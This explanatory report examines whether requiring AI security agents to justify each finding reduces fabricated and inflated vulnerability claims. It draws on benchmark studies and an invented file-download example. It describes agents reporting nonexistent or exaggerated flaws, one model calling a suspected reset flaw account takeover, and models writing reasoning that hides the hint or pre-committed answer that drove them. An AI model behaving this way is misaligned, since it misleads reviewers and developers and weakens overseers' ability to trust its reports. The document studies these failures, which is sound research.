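# Requiring AI agents to justify their findings: does it reduce fabricated and inflated claims?

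## What is an agent asked to justify, and why might that help?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal in repeated steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a search, and reads the result before choosing the next. Software companies now use such agents to list security problems in their own code. Each entry in the list is a finding, which is the agent's claim that a specific problem exists in what it examined. Many findings are correct, but others describe problems that do not exist or exaggerate small ones, and the person who receives the list often cannot tell which is which without redoing much of the work.

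A common response to fabricated and inflated claims is a justification requirement, which is an instruction or a form with fixed fields that makes the agent state, for each finding, what an attacker would gain, how the attack would work and what conditions it depends on. For example, according to *Use Claude Security* by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, every finding from its code scanner has a field called "Why Claude believes it", which covers the exploit scenario, its preconditions and the impact. An agent that has to fill in such fields might report fewer false findings, or it might report the same ones with more argument attached.

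False reports waste a lot of time for the people who receive them. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports that outsiders sent to its reward scheme were low-quality AI output, and only around 5% of reports were valid. In January 2026, the project's founder announced the end of the scheme. Good agents now do far better. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Claude models by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). That percentage covers only the reviewed findings, out of 37,966 candidates.

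### The vocabulary of a security finding

Most of the direct evidence comes from software security, where agents look for vulnerabilities. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) quotes the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in software or hardware that "when exploited, results in a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen other definitions, most of which also require that someone could exploit the weakness. Under these definitions, a flaw that no attacker can use is not a vulnerability, so the attack path, its preconditions and its impact are part of any claim to have found a vulnerability.

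A CVE number is a public identifier for one vulnerability in particular versions of a product. CWE is a catalogue of types of weakness. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that it does not measure risk. When a published vulnerability has no details, NVD staff assume the worst case and score it 10.0, so leaving out preconditions can raise a score.

The exploit path is the sequence of steps from something an attacker controls to the harmful effect. A precondition is anything that must already be true for that path to work, such as a setting, a privilege or a leaked key. The newest version of CVSS has a partial counterpart called Attack Requirements, which covers "deployment and execution conditions or variables" of the vulnerable system (specification quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*). Impact is what the attacker gains, or what breaks, if the path works.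 A proof of concept (PoC) is a program or input meant to show that someone can trigger the vulnerability, and running one settles many disputes.

Whether a precondition matters depends on the threat model, a statement of what a system protects, against whom, and what it assumes it can trust. Claude Security keeps a threat model for each project, with notes on who can reach the code and which risks the owner has accepted, and uses it to rate findings. The agent drafts the threat model from the code, so the draft can miss deployment facts that aren't in the code. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users of a competing scanner, Codex Security, to edit the threat model first when findings appear in unexpected places.

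Older tools rely on static analysis, which examines code without running it. Many of them search for a route from a source, where outside input enters the program, to a sink, where the program does something dangerous such as running a system command. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives a small Java program on which this method fails. The program stores a user's input in a lookup table under one key, then fetches a harmless fixed value from a different key and passes it to a system command. Two popular tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, both raise an alarm because they track that user data went into the table and that data came out, but not which entry came out. A human auditor sees at once that the user's input never reaches the command, and an agent that reads the code carefully enough can see this too.

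### A file-download page, reported four ways

The following case is invented. A company's website has a page from which visitors download product manuals. The visitor's browser sends a file name, and the server looks for that file in a folder called "manuals". An agent reads the code and reports that the page lets a visitor read files outside the folder. The type of weakness is path traversal. As MITRE's *CWE-22* explains, operating systems treat a short sequence of dots as "the folder above", so a file name that contains the sequence can lead out of the folder where it should stay. The agent fills in three fields:

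- Exploit path: A visitor requests a file name that includes the sequence for "the folder above". The page joins the name to the location of the manuals folder without checking it. The server opens whatever file lies at the resulting location and sends back the contents.
- Preconditions: None. Anyone can open the page without logging in.
- Impact: The visitor can read every file that the web server's account can read, including a settings file with the database password.

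If all of this is true, the company has a serious problem and a good report about it.

The agent could write the same report about code that is safe. In this version, the page calls a helper function in another part of the code before it opens a file. The helper works out the file's final location and rejects anything outside the manuals folder, a defence that MITRE recommends. The agent read the page but never opened the helper, so it reported a problem that does not exist. This is a fabricated finding. Its three fields match those of the true report word for word, so a reader cannot tell the two apart from the reports alone.

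Such errors are common in practice. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), language-model detectors flagged data flows as vulnerable even though the path included a proper check, and this mistake accounted for more than 15% of the false positives in seven of twelve setups. But an agent can't dismiss a finding just because it spots a check. MITRE gives the example of a filter that removes only the first instance of a dangerous sequence, so an attack that repeats the sequence still works. OpenAI describes a similar case in which the data flow was clear, but there was a bug only if later changes to the input made an earlier validation step ineffective.

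In a third version, the helper is gone, but the page sits behind the administrator's login. The path works, but "Preconditions: None" is false. Whether the page is still a vulnerability depends on the threat model. It gives nothing new to administrators who may already read every file on the server, but it is a breach if a hosting company runs the server and keeps the database password from its customers' administrators. On Anthropic's severity scale, a "critical" finding must require no login and no special conditions, so one hidden precondition can move a finding down a level or more. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) found the same weakness in agent-written exploits that failed validation. Some entered through test or example code that outside users cannot call, and others replaced parts of the environment with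 stand-ins.

In the last version, anyone can open the page again and there is still no check, but the server's account can read only one file outside the folder, a public licence notice. The agent writes "full takeover of the server" under impact. MITRE's list of consequences for path traversal ranges from reading a file to overwriting programs and executing code, so an agent that bases the impact on the category instead of the specific page can pick the worst entry. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of professional-style penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), records a similar real case, in which a model described a suspected password-reset flaw as account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or opened a session. Another tester working on the same flaw told the model to state that full exploitation had not happened, and the submitted report included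 that statement.

The administrator-only report and the takeover report are both inflated findings. Each describes a real problem, but the agent understated the preconditions in the first and overstated the impact in the second. A reviewer should delete fabricated findings but correct inflated ones, because deleting an inflated finding means losing a real problem.

### Filtering and testability

The requirement could change what the agent reports. To write out the exploit path for the download page, the agent has to trace the file name from the visitor's request to the moment the server opens the file. When it reaches the helper function along the way, it can't complete the path, so it drops the finding. We can call this effect filtering.

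Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, used instructions based on this logic when they tested an open-source scanning agent, DeepSec, on a production codebase. In a separate session, the model that produced a finding must restate it in one sentence, including its source, sink and impact, and say what the attacker controls at the start. If the restated claim is incoherent, the model treats it as probably false. The model must then construct a concrete attack scenario, under the rule "If you can't, it's likely a false positive." These instructions apply to existing findings, whereas a justification requirement applies the same test when the agent reports a finding. Filtering also risks dropping a real problem because the path runs through many files and the agent loses track of it. The instructions warn the model not to dismiss a real issue because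 the exploit looks complex.

The requirement could instead help the next reader by making claims testable, even if the agent's list of findings stays the same. A reviewer told that "the download page is insecure" wouldn't know what to check, but could settle the claim "anyone can open the page without logging in" in a minute by opening the page. In *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, an article for the security training company SANS, Sims distinguishes a lead, which is worth investigating, from a validated finding, which someone has tested. His checklist for validating a lead covers much the same ground as the three fields, plus the exact steps to reproduce the behaviour. Projects that receive many reports, such as the Linux kernel, publish their own reporting rules. *Beyond True or False* (2026) adds that a proof of concept or a repair cannot be valid if it rests on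 the wrong root cause, so a wrong explanation does damage even when the verdict "vulnerable" is right.

The reviewer can also be an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, although *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) cautions that the report under review may bias the judge. The system in that paper therefore returns to the code to rebuild the path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation and check the preconditions. The final report shows any preconditions the system could not resolve.

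Specific statements help a reviewer only if the reviewer can easily find the evidence for them. In *Beyond Automation*, 20 testers with language models and 20 without attacked the same practice network for eight hours. The model-assisted group produced 2,250 files of logs and other records, and the evidence for a single finding was often spread across several files. Despite explicit definitions and structured templates, experts rejected 25.5% of that group's 411 candidate findings, compared with about 19% of the unassisted group's 139. They rejected some findings because they overlapped with others, so neither percentage counts only false findings. The study also did not compare reports with and without a template.

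### The rival hypothesis

A model that can invent a bug can also invent its exploit path and impact. The usual term is confabulation, meaning a fluent, confident account with no basis in the evidence, produced without intent to deceive. Ding and colleagues list invented programming interfaces and disjointed exploit paths among the things models present with full confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code, as though the request for a vulnerability implied that one existed. A form could make this worse. If it has a field for "exploit path" but no way to answer "I could not find one", an agent built to complete tasks will tend to supply something.

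If the rival hypothesis is right, the fields also harm the reader. Ding and colleagues point out that reviewers used to treat a clear, well-organised report as a sign of careful work, and that language models have made this sign less reliable. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* describes the same problem for open-source maintainers, who receive generated reports with impact statements and sometimes a convincing-looking proof of concept. It proposes asking for the prompt, the tools the agent could use and the number of attempts it made, and treating the report as a summary.

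### What each hypothesis predicts

Two measurements separate these possibilities. The false-report rate is the share of reported findings that reviewers do not confirm. Galea Curmi and Wilde compute it as

(FP + U + B) / (TP + FP + U + B)

where TP counts true findings, FP false ones, U those that stayed unresolved and B those where something blocked the attempt at proof. They avoid the classical false-positive rate, which divides false alarms by all the places where no problem exists, because nobody can count those places in a live codebase. *Revelio* (2026), which describes an agent that hunts for memory errors, uses the share of claimed vulnerabilities that are invalid, and it treats a claim as invalid if the agent's demonstration does not reproduce, even if the bug is real. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

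Recall is the share of the real problems that the agent reports. *Revelio* measures it against 100 known vulnerabilities. Live code has no such list, so Galea Curmi and Wilde used as their list the 265 separate security flaws that their 24 combinations of model and software found and later checks confirmed. The best single combination found 60.4% of these over two runs.

| Hypothesis | False-report rate | Recall | Truth of the filled-in fields |
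|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Falls | Holds, or drops where the agent cannot trace a real path | Mostly true in the findings that remain |
| Testability | Unchanged in the agent's output; falls once someone tests the fields | Unchanged in the agent's output | Sometimes false, but specific enough for a test to expose |
| Rival hypothesis | Unchanged, or higher | Unchanged | False in fabricated findings, and often in real ones too |

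A hypothetical example shows why both measurements are necessary. A codebase contains 80 real problems, and an agent reports 100 findings, of which 60 are real. Its false-report rate is 40% and its recall is 75%. Under a justification requirement, the agent reports only 50 findings. If 45 of them are real, the false-report rate falls to 10% and recall to 56%, so the requirement has removed most of the false findings but also some real ones. If only 30 are real, the agent is reporting less but no more accurately. The number of false reports still halves, from 40 to 20, but the false-report rate stays at 40% and recall falls to 37.5%.

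Testability and the rival hypothesis both predict that the false-report rate and recall will stay the same, so measuring these on the agent's output alone cannot distinguish the two. Their predictions differ at the review stage, where the test is whether a reviewer who has the fields reaches the right verdict more often than one who has only the claim. Different hypotheses can also hold for different fields of the same report. An agent might honestly trace the path through the download page and drop the finding when it reaches the helper function, but still write "full takeover" whenever a path does go through.

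## Does asking for path, preconditions and impact lower the number of false findings?

A direct test would run the same agent on the same code with and without the justification requirement, then compare false-report rates and recall. The published experiments come close, but each also changes something else, such as the amount of code the model sees or the number of steps it takes.

### One production codebase, two prompts

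Galea Curmi and Wilde ran their 24 combinations of model and software on about 150 files of a production system that relays requests to AI models. The flaws in that code were not public, so the models could not recall them from training. They counted a finding as confirmed after a model from a different family had reviewed it and a proof of concept had worked.

Four of the models did the task under both a minimal and an engineered prompt. The minimal prompt has four sentences, which instruct the model to look for vulnerabilities, run nothing, use the output format and skip files that are not production code. The engineered prompt adds a severity rubric, a table of about 27 vulnerability categories, a list of ways around login checks and guidance on false positives. Under that guidance, the model should look for defences, such as input cleaning or a login check that wraps the code, and should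 not report a problem that such a defence fully blocks. Each cell below gives the two-run average under the minimal prompt, then under the engineered one.

| Model | Confirmed security findings per run | False-report rate | False reports per run (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 → 86.5 | 10.0% → 6.5% | 9 → 6 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 → 91.5 | 18.4% → 11.2% | 16 → 12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 → 21 | 32.3% → 20.8% | 6 → 6 |
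| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 → 71.5 | 13.3% → 28.4% | 5 → 28 |

The last column follows from the other two. If 80 confirmed findings make up 90% of a model's reports, the model made about 89 reports, and 9 of them were false.

GPT-5.5 and Composer-2.5 reported more real problems and fewer false ones under the engineered prompt. Gemma-4-31B, a small model, reported more real problems and about as many false ones as before. GLM-5.1 reported 41 more real problems per run, but also about 24 more false ones. Its cost per run rose from $13 to $71, so the longer prompt probably led it to report more of both by making it search much more.

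These results provide little evidence about the justification requirement, because neither prompt contains it. The models had to restate each finding with its source, sink, impact and threat model only in the second session, when they re-examined their own findings, and that session was identical for both prompts. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the rubric, categories and advice on defences. It also covers only two runs per prompt on one codebase. GPT-5.5 confirmed 88 findings in one run under the minimal prompt and 72 in the other, a wider gap than the one between the two prompts. GLM-5.1 found 36 and 25 under the minimal prompt and 81 and 62 under the engineered one, a change too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

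Another condition in the same study comes slightly closer to testing this requirement. Galea Curmi and Wilde used static analysis to list the attacker's inputs, the dangerous operations and the protective checks in each file. They attached a small task to each check, such as verifying that a test on the host name really blocks the attack, and added the list to the engineered prompt. This did not reliably make the models' reports more accurate. Compared with the engineered prompt alone, the false-report rate rose for GPT-5.5 (6.5% to 8.4%), Composer-2.5 (11.2% to 13.5%) and Gemma-4-31B (20.8% to 27.0%). It fell for GLM-5.1, from 28.4% to 15.7%, but that model's confirmed findings also halved, to 35.5.

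### What the models threw away

Every finding in the table above had already passed that second session, and nobody measured the false-report rate without it. However, Galea Curmi and Wilde sent the 1,232 reports that models had explicitly rejected in 24 runs (12 models, two runs each) through the same later review. The review found that 680 were true, 541 were false and 11 were uncertain.

More than half of the dropped reports were correct, but the models lost fewer real problems than that suggests, because they often dropped a report when they had already kept another of the same problem. If each problem is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 real problems, including ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and lost 455, or about 10%.

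The session seems to lower the false-report rate. About 44% of the dropped reports were false, while the security findings that the same 12 models kept had false-report rates between 5.5% and 30.1%. The comparison is rough because the dropped reports include duplicates and ordinary bugs. The effect also can't all come from restating the claim, since the same instructions make the model reread the whole file, follow its imports and check the version history.

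The share of real problems lost varied a great deal between models. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped only nine reports and kept 98% of the real problems it had found, while DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 kept 77%. Both ended with very low false-report rates for security findings. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 5.9%, and DeepSeek's 5.5% was the lowest of all 24 combinations. Comparing only these rates would make the two models look equally good, even though DeepSeek discarded far more of its real problems.

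Part of this loss may come from the rule that a finding is probably false if the model can't construct an attack. The detector in *VulAgent* (2025) also works from a stated trigger path and stated assumptions, but it discards a finding only if protections ahead of the dangerous operation block every feasible route to it, or if there is other clear evidence against the path. It passes uncertain cases on with a short explanation. This rule would probably miss fewer real problems but let more false ones through.

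### Asking about impact and conditions separately

In several other experiments, a model judges whether an alarm from a static-analysis tool is real. The list of alarms stays fixed, so any change in the results must come from how the model judges them. Improvement is also easier here than with a good agent's findings, because most of these alarms are false, while most of the agent's findings are true.

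Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, came closest to testing the individual parts of a justification. Their system, BugLens, judged 120 alarms in the sound code of the Linux kernel, of which 22 were real bugs. They compared three ways of asking:

- The simple prompt asks whether the reported case is vulnerable.
- The staged version first asks about impact: if an attacker controlled this value completely, could anything harmful follow? For alarms that pass, it asks which conditions must hold for the program to reach the dangerous operation, and which checks limit the value on the way.
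- The guided version adds detailed instructions and worked examples to the second stage. For instance, it explains the difference between a check that rejects a bad value and one that overwrites it.

Each cell below gives how many of the 22 real bugs the model found, then how many of the 98 false alarms it accepted.

| Model | Simple | Staged | Staged and guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4 / 7 | 12 / 1 | 22 / 3 |
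| o1 | 4 / 6 | 14 / 6 | 19 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 / 23 | 15 / 7 | 21 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 / 24 | 8 / 4 | 10 / 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 / 51 | 5 / 2 | 9 / 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17 / 42 | 12 / 6 | 18 / 7 |

The false-report rate falls for all six models, from between 55% and 71% under the simple prompt to between 12% and 30% under the guided version. But two models also missed more real bugs. Under the simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed only one of the 22 bugs but accepted about half of the false alarms. Under the guided version it missed 13 bugs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 12. o3-mini and o1 accepted the fewest alarms under the simple prompt, but they also rejected nearly all the real bugs, so the guided questions mainly helped them accept real bugs they had rejected before.

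The simple prompt came with a snippet of code, while the staged system could look up functions elsewhere in the kernel, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of better questions from the effect of more code. Comparing the staged and guided versions is cleaner because only the instructions and examples change. Across the six models, the guided version found 99 of a possible 132 real bugs, up from 66 for the staged version, and accepted 30 false alarms, up slightly from 26. Detailed questions about preconditions kept real bugs from being dismissed but did not further reduce false alarms.

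Li and colleagues attribute this to models taking a shortcut. When a model notices a check on the attacker's value, it tends to conclude that the code is safe. They give the example of a function that limits a number to the size of an array, but only when a certain setting is on. When the setting is off, the number passes through unchanged and the bug is real. The guidance makes the model work out when each check applies.

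They also tested the impact question alone. When told to assume complete control and ignore all checks, o3-mini dismissed 60 of the 98 false alarms and none of the real bugs. For example, it could dismiss alarms about the kernel's clock counter, which is designed to overflow and does so harmlessly. Without the assumption, o3-mini dismissed 85 false alarms but also five real bugs. The other models followed the same pattern. Across all six models, the assumption cut missed bugs from 28 to 5 but roughly doubled accepted false alarms, from 141 to 288.

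This suggests ordering the fields of a justification so that an agent first states the impact of a successful attack, drops the finding if there is none, and only then examines the preconditions. An agent that weighs both at once may dismiss a real bug because of a check it has not examined. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 22 bugs in one part of one program and from models of early 2025. The team also wrote its guidance in response to mistakes it had seen during development, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar code.

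### Better questions or more code?

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much the additional code matters. The study, done at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used 433 alarms that company staff had already classified, 328 as false and 105 as real. Each of four models judged every alarm three times, and its majority verdict counted. The ranges below are across the four models.

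| What the model received | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept | False-report rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% | 71–74% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 24–40% | 76–94% | 71–72% |
| Examples of true and false alarms | 43–72% | 59–83% | 54–74% |
| Surrounding code, including calling and called functions | 84–96% | 65–86% | 15–37% |
| Conditions along the path, from static analysis | 94–98% | 75–88% | 7–17% |

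Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the false-report rate. The models kept more real bugs but removed fewer false alarms, so they had mostly become more likely to agree with the tool. Giving them access to the surrounding code made a much larger difference. This comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the code, because LLM4SA, the method that supplies it, uses its own prompt. *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models* (Wagner, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that this prompt also includes step-by-step reasoning and examples. But those two techniques achieved much less when Du and colleagues tried them without the code.

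The last row is the study's closest equivalent to an exploit path. Static analysis extracts the conditions along the path from source to sink, and the model works out whether they can all hold at once, fetching more code as needed. Compared with giving the model only the surrounding code, this lowered the false-report rate for every model, for example from 37% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 23% to 16% for DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o also kept fewer real bugs (75% instead of 84%), while Claude Opus 4 and Qwen-3-Coder kept more. Reasoning about a path therefore seems to help, at least when a reliable tool has supplied it.

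*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) also gave models the path instead of asking for it. Its long prompt contains the source-to-sink path traced by CodeQL, 10 to 20 rules about the type of weakness, and a checklist. The paper compares this prompt with a short one on ten models, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here is higher when a model catches false alarms without dismissing real weaknesses.

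The short prompt included different amounts of code for the two sets of alarms. For the OWASP Java Benchmark, a collection of small test programs, it included the entire file, and the long prompt raised the score for seven models and lowered it for three, with a median gain of 0.06. For 58 alarms from seven real projects, the short prompt included only five lines on either side of each step, and the long prompt raised the score for nine models, with a median gain of 0.21. The much larger gain where the short prompt left out most of the code fits the Tencent result, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

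The average hides large differences between models. On the real projects, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.62 to 0.37, because it dismissed only 8 of the 35 false alarms under the long prompt. GPT-5 rose from 0.62 to 0.96: it dismissed 32 of the 35 and none of the 23 real vulnerabilities. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, dismissed 33, but with them went five real vulnerabilities. (These counts follow from the published percentages.)

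In at least one example, changing only the form of the question changed the verdict. *Vulnhalla* (Kosman, 2025) describes a test that the security company CyberArk ran on its own tool. The test used a short C program that copies up to 16 characters into a space large enough to hold them. CodeQL raises an alarm because the copy depends on the size of the source rather than the destination. Given one line of the program, or a few lines around it, ChatGPT answered that it needed more code. Given the whole program, it wrongly called the alarm a real bug. It reached the right answer only when the prompt required it to first state where each variable was declared, how large it was, whether its size changed and what checks applied to it.

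According to Kosman, the original question prompted the model to confirm a pattern that was in fact there. The new questions directed it to the sizes, which determine whether the pattern is harmful. But this is a single toy program, and the questions were written by someone who understood this type of bug. CyberArk's tool needs a different set of questions for each type of bug. A general field labelled "exploit path" doesn't show an agent where to look.

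The company's larger trial covered 14 CodeQL rules on 100 open-source projects, and the tool cut 2,652 alarms to 442. The trial did not include a comparison run without the questions. Kosman confirmed 144 of the 442 remaining alarms as real, so about two thirds were false. Two rules, both about the input function scanf, account for 136 of the 144. Seven of the other rules produced no confirmed issues. Nobody checked how many real bugs were among the 2,210 alarms that the tool removed.

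The evidence so far comes from models that see only the code they are given. A scanning agent can open any file, so extra code in the prompt helps it less. When Galea Curmi and Wilde added a CodeQL map of function calls and data flows to the engineered prompt, the false-report rate fell slightly for GPT-5.5 (6.5% to 5.3%) and stayed about level for GLM-5.1. It rose from 11.2% to 18.3% for Composer-2.5 and from 20.8% to 32.9% for Gemma-4-31B. A justification requirement would help such an agent only if it made the agent open the right file, such as the one containing the helper function in the file-download example.

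*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* sorted 5,896 false positives, from both language-model and traditional tools, by root cause. Careful tracing could prevent the 861 (15%) in which the tool lost track of the code across function boundaries and the 543 (9%) in which it overlooked an important point in complicated code. But in 3,734 cases (63%), the tool misjudged the role of a point in the program, for instance as a source or a sink. An agent that mistakes trusted data for attacker input can trace an accurate path from it and still report a problem that does not exist. To avoid that error, the agent must also meet the other half of the requirement and correctly state what the attacker controls.

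### Templates that make an agent trace the code

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested agents that could search a whole code repository but not run the code. The agents either reasoned freely or had to fill in a template with their premises, a trace of what the code does, and a conclusion drawn from the two. Agents had the same access to the code in both conditions, which removes the main problem with the studies of alarms.

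In the main task, the agent received two proposed fixes for the same bug and had to decide whether they would produce the same test results. One pair of fixes was meant to print the last two digits of a year. When the agent reasoned freely, it judged them equivalent because it assumed that a function called "format" was the one built into Python. The template required a trace, so the agent looked up the function and found that the project had its own "format", which expects a date, so the first fix would crash.

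This task is not a search for vulnerabilities, but a claim that two fixes differ is similar to a finding, since it alleges that something specific goes wrong. The template treats it that way: an agent that claims a difference must name a test whose result changes and trace the code that changes it. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%. The published percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 different ones:

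- False claims of a difference fell from 22 to 7.
- Correctly identified differences rose from 55 to 58.

When these claims are treated as findings, the false-report rate was 29% without the template and 11% with it, while recall rose from 79% to 83%. This is the best evidence so far for the filtering hypothesis, because most of the false claims disappeared without a loss in recall.

However, the agent also took 2.8 times as many steps with the template. It may have improved only because it looked at more code, and telling it to spend longer on each case might have worked as well. Ugare and Chandra did not test this, but another of their tasks provides some evidence. The agent had to locate a bug from a failing test, and in one version it received all the relevant code at once and could not search. In that version, Claude Opus 4.5 covered every faulty location within its first five guesses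 for 23 of 36 bugs with the template and 20 without it. When the agent had to search for the code itself, the template raised the figure from 26 to 31 of 43. The template may therefore help even without extra searching, but a difference of three bugs could be chance.

The benefit also depended on the model. On a further 200 pairs of fixes, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 87.0% to 93.0% and that of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 84.5% to 91.5%. On questions about how code behaves, Opus rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, while Sonnet stayed at about 84%. On a larger set of 90 bugs to locate, Opus improved slightly, but Sonnet's first guess was right for 16.7% of the bugs with the template, compared with 20.0% without it.

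Nor does the template guarantee that the agent actually traces anything. In some of the remaining errors, the agent assumed what a function did despite the instructions, or guessed from its name when the source was unavailable. On one question, it carefully traced five functions and described a case that the code supposedly failed to handle. Code further along already handled it. The answer was detailed, confident and wrong, much like the fabricated finding about the download page. (Whether the stated reasoning is true even when the verdict is right is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

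### Before the verdict or after it

The agents in that study wrote their conclusion last. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a justification can change the verdict only if it comes first or if the agent is free to go back and withdraw the finding. Kosman gives the same reason for requiring answers before the decision.

Wagner and colleagues used this order in their answer format, which asks for an explanation and then a score from 0 to 10 for how much the model agrees with the alarm. In a preliminary test on more than 1,500 alarms with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning worked better than a default prompt. Du and colleagues saw no such benefit with newer models, and suggest that those models had already learned to reason in training. If so, the order of the visible fields matters less for current models, which often work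 through a problem before they write an answer.

The score also made it possible to keep more real problems by dismissing fewer alarms, which a plain yes-or-no verdict does not allow. Wagner and colleagues dismissed an alarm only if its score was below 1, so a weak "no" from the model could not remove a real problem. Under this rule, some models caught about 62.5% of the false alarms in a benchmark without dismissing any real weaknesses. On 114 alarms from a real project, the best model caught about 34%.

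The DeepSec scanner that Galea Curmi and Wilde used mixes the two orders. Its instructions require the model to restate the claim before reaching a verdict, but its output format puts the verdict first, followed by five to ten sentences of reasoning. The output alone does not show whether the model did the reasoning beforehand or wrote it to fit a verdict it had already given.

In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing to an opinion tend to look for arguments that defend it. The parallel with language models is loose, because people in these experiments care what the audience thinks of them, and nothing shows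 that a model's output depends on a similar motive. Still, the prediction for both is that asking for reasons before a judgement is made should improve it, while asking afterwards should add justification without improving it.

None of the studies above tested this prediction by asking the same model the same questions before the verdict in one condition and after it in the other. The prediction matters for how companies word the requirement, because an agent that fills in the exploit path, preconditions and impact only when it writes its report has usually already decided that the problem exists. The template that reduced false claims in Ugare and Chandra's experiment was part of the agent's instructions from the start, so the agent had the list of required evidence while it was still reading the code.

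## Is the stated reasoning true when the finding is right?

An agent can be right that a problem exists and wrong about why. Suppose the file-download page has the weak filter from MITRE's example, which an attacker can get past by repeating the dangerous sequence. The agent reports that the page is vulnerable because it never checks the file name. That explanation is false, and a developer who relies on it may add the filter the page already has. False-report rates don't count this error, because reviewers confirm a finding once they agree that the problem exists.

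An explanation is accurate if it matches the code, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It can be accurate without being faithful. For example, a model might flag the download page because pages that open files by name are often vulnerable, then write an exploit path that happens to be correct. The reviewer can still use that path to find the bug. But when a model works this way, requiring a path doesn't filter its findings, because it settles on "vulnerable" before writing the path.

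### Explanations that follow the answer

Most research on faithfulness concerns chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2023 test by Turpin and colleagues, who ordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

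Later tests planted a hint, such as a suggested answer, and counted how often a model that followed the hint admitted it. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A security report corresponds to the final answer, so it may omit influences that appear in the agent's working notes. Some researchers object that hint tests exaggerate the problem, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge this objection.

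Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions. Asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing in one of them that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Depending on the model, between 0.04% and about 13% of 4,834 question pairs showed this kind of contradiction across the 15 models tested. The researchers also found traces of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer the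 model settles before it starts to reason.

Scanning agents read code through tools, which may affect whether their stated reasoning is true. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hints about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. All 15 were less likely, by 8 to 77 percentage points, to state that they were following the hint when it came from the tool. The hints concerned matters such as political views, so the result may not apply to comments or names in code.

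A case in Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), *Would This Change Your Answer?*, does involve code. A script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a random number. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B said that randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 9, although the function's arithmetic gives 2 to 11. After the inputs were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake once in 30 answers. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, and only the renaming test revealed this. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict which prompt changes would matter.

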